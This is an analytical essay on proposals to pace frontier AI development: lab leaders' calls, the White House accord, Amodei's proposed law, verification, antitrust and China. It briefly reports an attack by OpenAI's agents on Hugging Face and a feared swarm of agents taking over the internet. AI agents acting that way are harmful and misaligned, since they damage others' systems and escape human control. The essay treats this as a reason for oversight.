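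Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the open letter's signatories wanted the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The letter would not bind any lab. OpenAI endorsed it as a company, but only on the view that the world will need to pace AI "at some point in the future" (statement reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*).

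Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who signed the letter, said that he and most of the other signatories he knew wanted a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *The Pacing of the Frontier*). A limit that high would not slow the present race, although it might stop a hard takeoff.

### Amodei's September call

Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, writing that "we must slow the pace" at which AI companies improve their models. One reason was that AI had begun to speed up the development of the next AI, which could outrun people's ability to control it. The other was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, which had convinced him that a swarm of more capable but no better aligned agents could do catastrophic damage. He feared that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within six to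 twelve months.

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step whatever anyone else did, and has since begun working with such evaluators. The other two steps were not binding on anyone. Amodei also said that pacing would not mean halting training or technical progress.

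Altman and Musk backed the call the same day, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026). Hassabis also supported the general direction. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs set aside years of feuds to endorse slower development within nine hours. Musk gave his support even though xAI was behind and a joint slowdown would tend to keep it there, but he gave up nothing by endorsing the idea.

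### The White House accord

On 29 September Donald Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83* that the accord covers AI in general, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for the technology. The companies agreed to controls on their models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary but "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

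The accord may well make the labs more careful, but it doesn't require them to slow down. Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, but on the day of the signing he also backed a rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

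### Amodei's November plan

On 30 November Amodei proposed a law that would include risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and government power to set the pace of frontier AI development. The last two measures would require labs to slow down.

Under the speed limit, a lab would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Whether to restrict such use is the biggest question in the pacing debate, according to the introduction to the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement*. The wait would matter most if AI became able to produce its own successor in days. Six generations would then require roughly a year to a year and a half of waiting, giving people time to study each model before it built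 another. During the wait, the lab could still develop the next model with help from the previous model, so the rule would slow progress without stopping it.

Government could also block "the training or deployment of models" that passed certain thresholds of ability without matching improvements in safety and security (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This is the strongest part of the plan because it takes the decision away from the lab. Its effect would depend on who set the thresholds and how easily they could change them.

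Altman and Brockman published their own memo the same day. They argued for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, which would require each lab to prove its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. They warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was "vastly beyond our understanding". In 2018 Brockman had wanted to tell people that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a race. By 2026 he was asking for limits that would also apply to his competitors, which is a more credible way to avoid a race.

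### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the big labs would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that tests and audits are fixed costs that a large company with one family of models can afford but the makers of many small custom models cannot. Terry (2026) also reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the plan met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

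Sacks is right about fixed costs, but the parts of the plan that slow AI down would mainly affect the leading companies. A company that adapts a small model for hospitals isn't trying to build that model's successor. Congress could address most of his objection by exempting models below a high level of ability. The exemption would also cover some small models that worry safety advocates because people can download them and remove the safeguards.

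Amodei also said, as quoted by Mowshowitz, that a federal law should mostly set a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying it should not protect a company from being sued. A company writing rules for its own benefit would probably want the opposite. But the leader has another selfish reason to like a slowdown, because it makes it harder for everyone else to catch up. Karpf thinks the AI industry should not police itself, least of all at the direction of the company that is winning. That is a good reason to have somebody else set the pace, but not a good reason to let the race continue.

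### Checking compliance

A lab in an assurance game needs to know whether its rivals have slowed down. Amodei proposes that embedded evaluators check whether a lab keeps its commitments, report incidents, and examine both its training process and its finished models. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside some banks.

Evaluators with real access would almost certainly notice a large training run, because it occupies many thousands of chips for weeks. They might miss better methods, which researchers can develop on small models and apply later. A lab could keep its promise not to train anything large and still be much further ahead at the end of the slowdown. There is also no agreed way to measure progress, and Mowshowitz quotes someone sympathetic to a speed limit who had "no idea" how to do it.

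The evaluators also have to tell the other labs quickly when one has stopped. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies can race to ruin if each is slow to learn that the other has stopped. An evaluator who reports only to the lab being evaluated, or to the public twice a year, does little to prevent that. An evaluator could confirm to the other labs within days that a training run had not started, without revealing any research.

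### Competition law

An agreement between companies to hold back a product looks much like a cartel. Since 1890, American law has banned agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and good motives are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument. AI labs could argue that their case is different because they would be agreeing on safety and not on price, but a lawyer would reasonably worry about an agreement between four competitors to release weaker products.

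In September Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. A law like the one he proposed in November avoids most of the difficulty, because each company would be obeying the government, not making a deal with its competitors. Congress could also exempt safety agreements. Competition law explains why labs might be slow to make a private pact, but it doesn't excuse them for failing to ask for a public rule or to slow down on their own.

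### Developers who do not join

If four labs slow down and a fifth doesn't, the fifth may soon lead. Amodei concludes that universal compliance requires a law. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of 0.30 for racing would make slowing down the better choice for each lab, whatever the other does. Racing alone would then bring 0.50, less than the 0.54 from slowing together, and racing against a racer would bring 0.15, less than the 0.16 from slowing alone. The labs wouldn't have to trust each other or agree about the danger.

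A law on AI has become more likely. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined calls for a bill, though the White House may resist (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). But on 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

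### China

An American law cannot directly slow a Chinese lab. Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China while seeking cooperation on safety. He welcomed the two governments' plan for a hotline to report AI incidents. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that America has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

The size of America's lead limits that argument. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. In September he had said that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gave "even an extra year or two". America would lose a one-year lead if it alone slowed down by two years, so he needs China to slow down as well, either by agreement or because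 it lacks chips.

China might slow down somewhat without either, because its labs partly follow American ones. Amodei complains of "industrial-scale distillation", in which a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers. If American labs released stronger models less often, Chinese labs would have less to copy. How much this would slow them is uncertain, and the effect would shrink as they caught up.

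The Chinese and American governments could agree to slow down despite distrusting each other, but both would need to believe that the danger is very great and be able to check that the other is slowing down. Suppose each considered the other's victory as bad as extinction, an enmity of 1, and humanity had a 90% chance of survival if both slowed down. Each would still prefer a joint slowdown if racing alone would leave humanity less than a 45% chance. Hassabis supports a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, but almost any government could sign that without slowing AI development.

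### Whether any lab has slowed

The leaders of the biggest labs have all endorsed slower development, and more than a thousand of their employees want the means to bring it about. There is much less evidence that the labs have slowed down. OpenAI's partial pause in August came after the attack by its own agents and before Amodei's call. In their account of the labs' pleas on 30 November, VandeHei and Allen describe no delay at OpenAI, Google or xAI.

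Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of six weeks or more, to improve the model's alignment and the company's protection against theft. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks is "very substantial" when American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from teams that push the frontier to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

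Anthropic's delay and staff moves are real evidence of a lab giving something up, and the staff moves are more convincing. Outsiders know the original November date only because Amodei mentioned it, and the delay doesn't affect the models Anthropic already sells. But researchers who spend months on safety are not making the next model more capable during that time. Anthropic acted alone and its competitors promised nothing in return, so this was not a joint slowdown.

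Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones, as Gangwar (2026) reports in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Amodei wants the law to make every lab wait 60 to 90 days. The difference of 46 to 76 days per model roughly measures how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to do the same.
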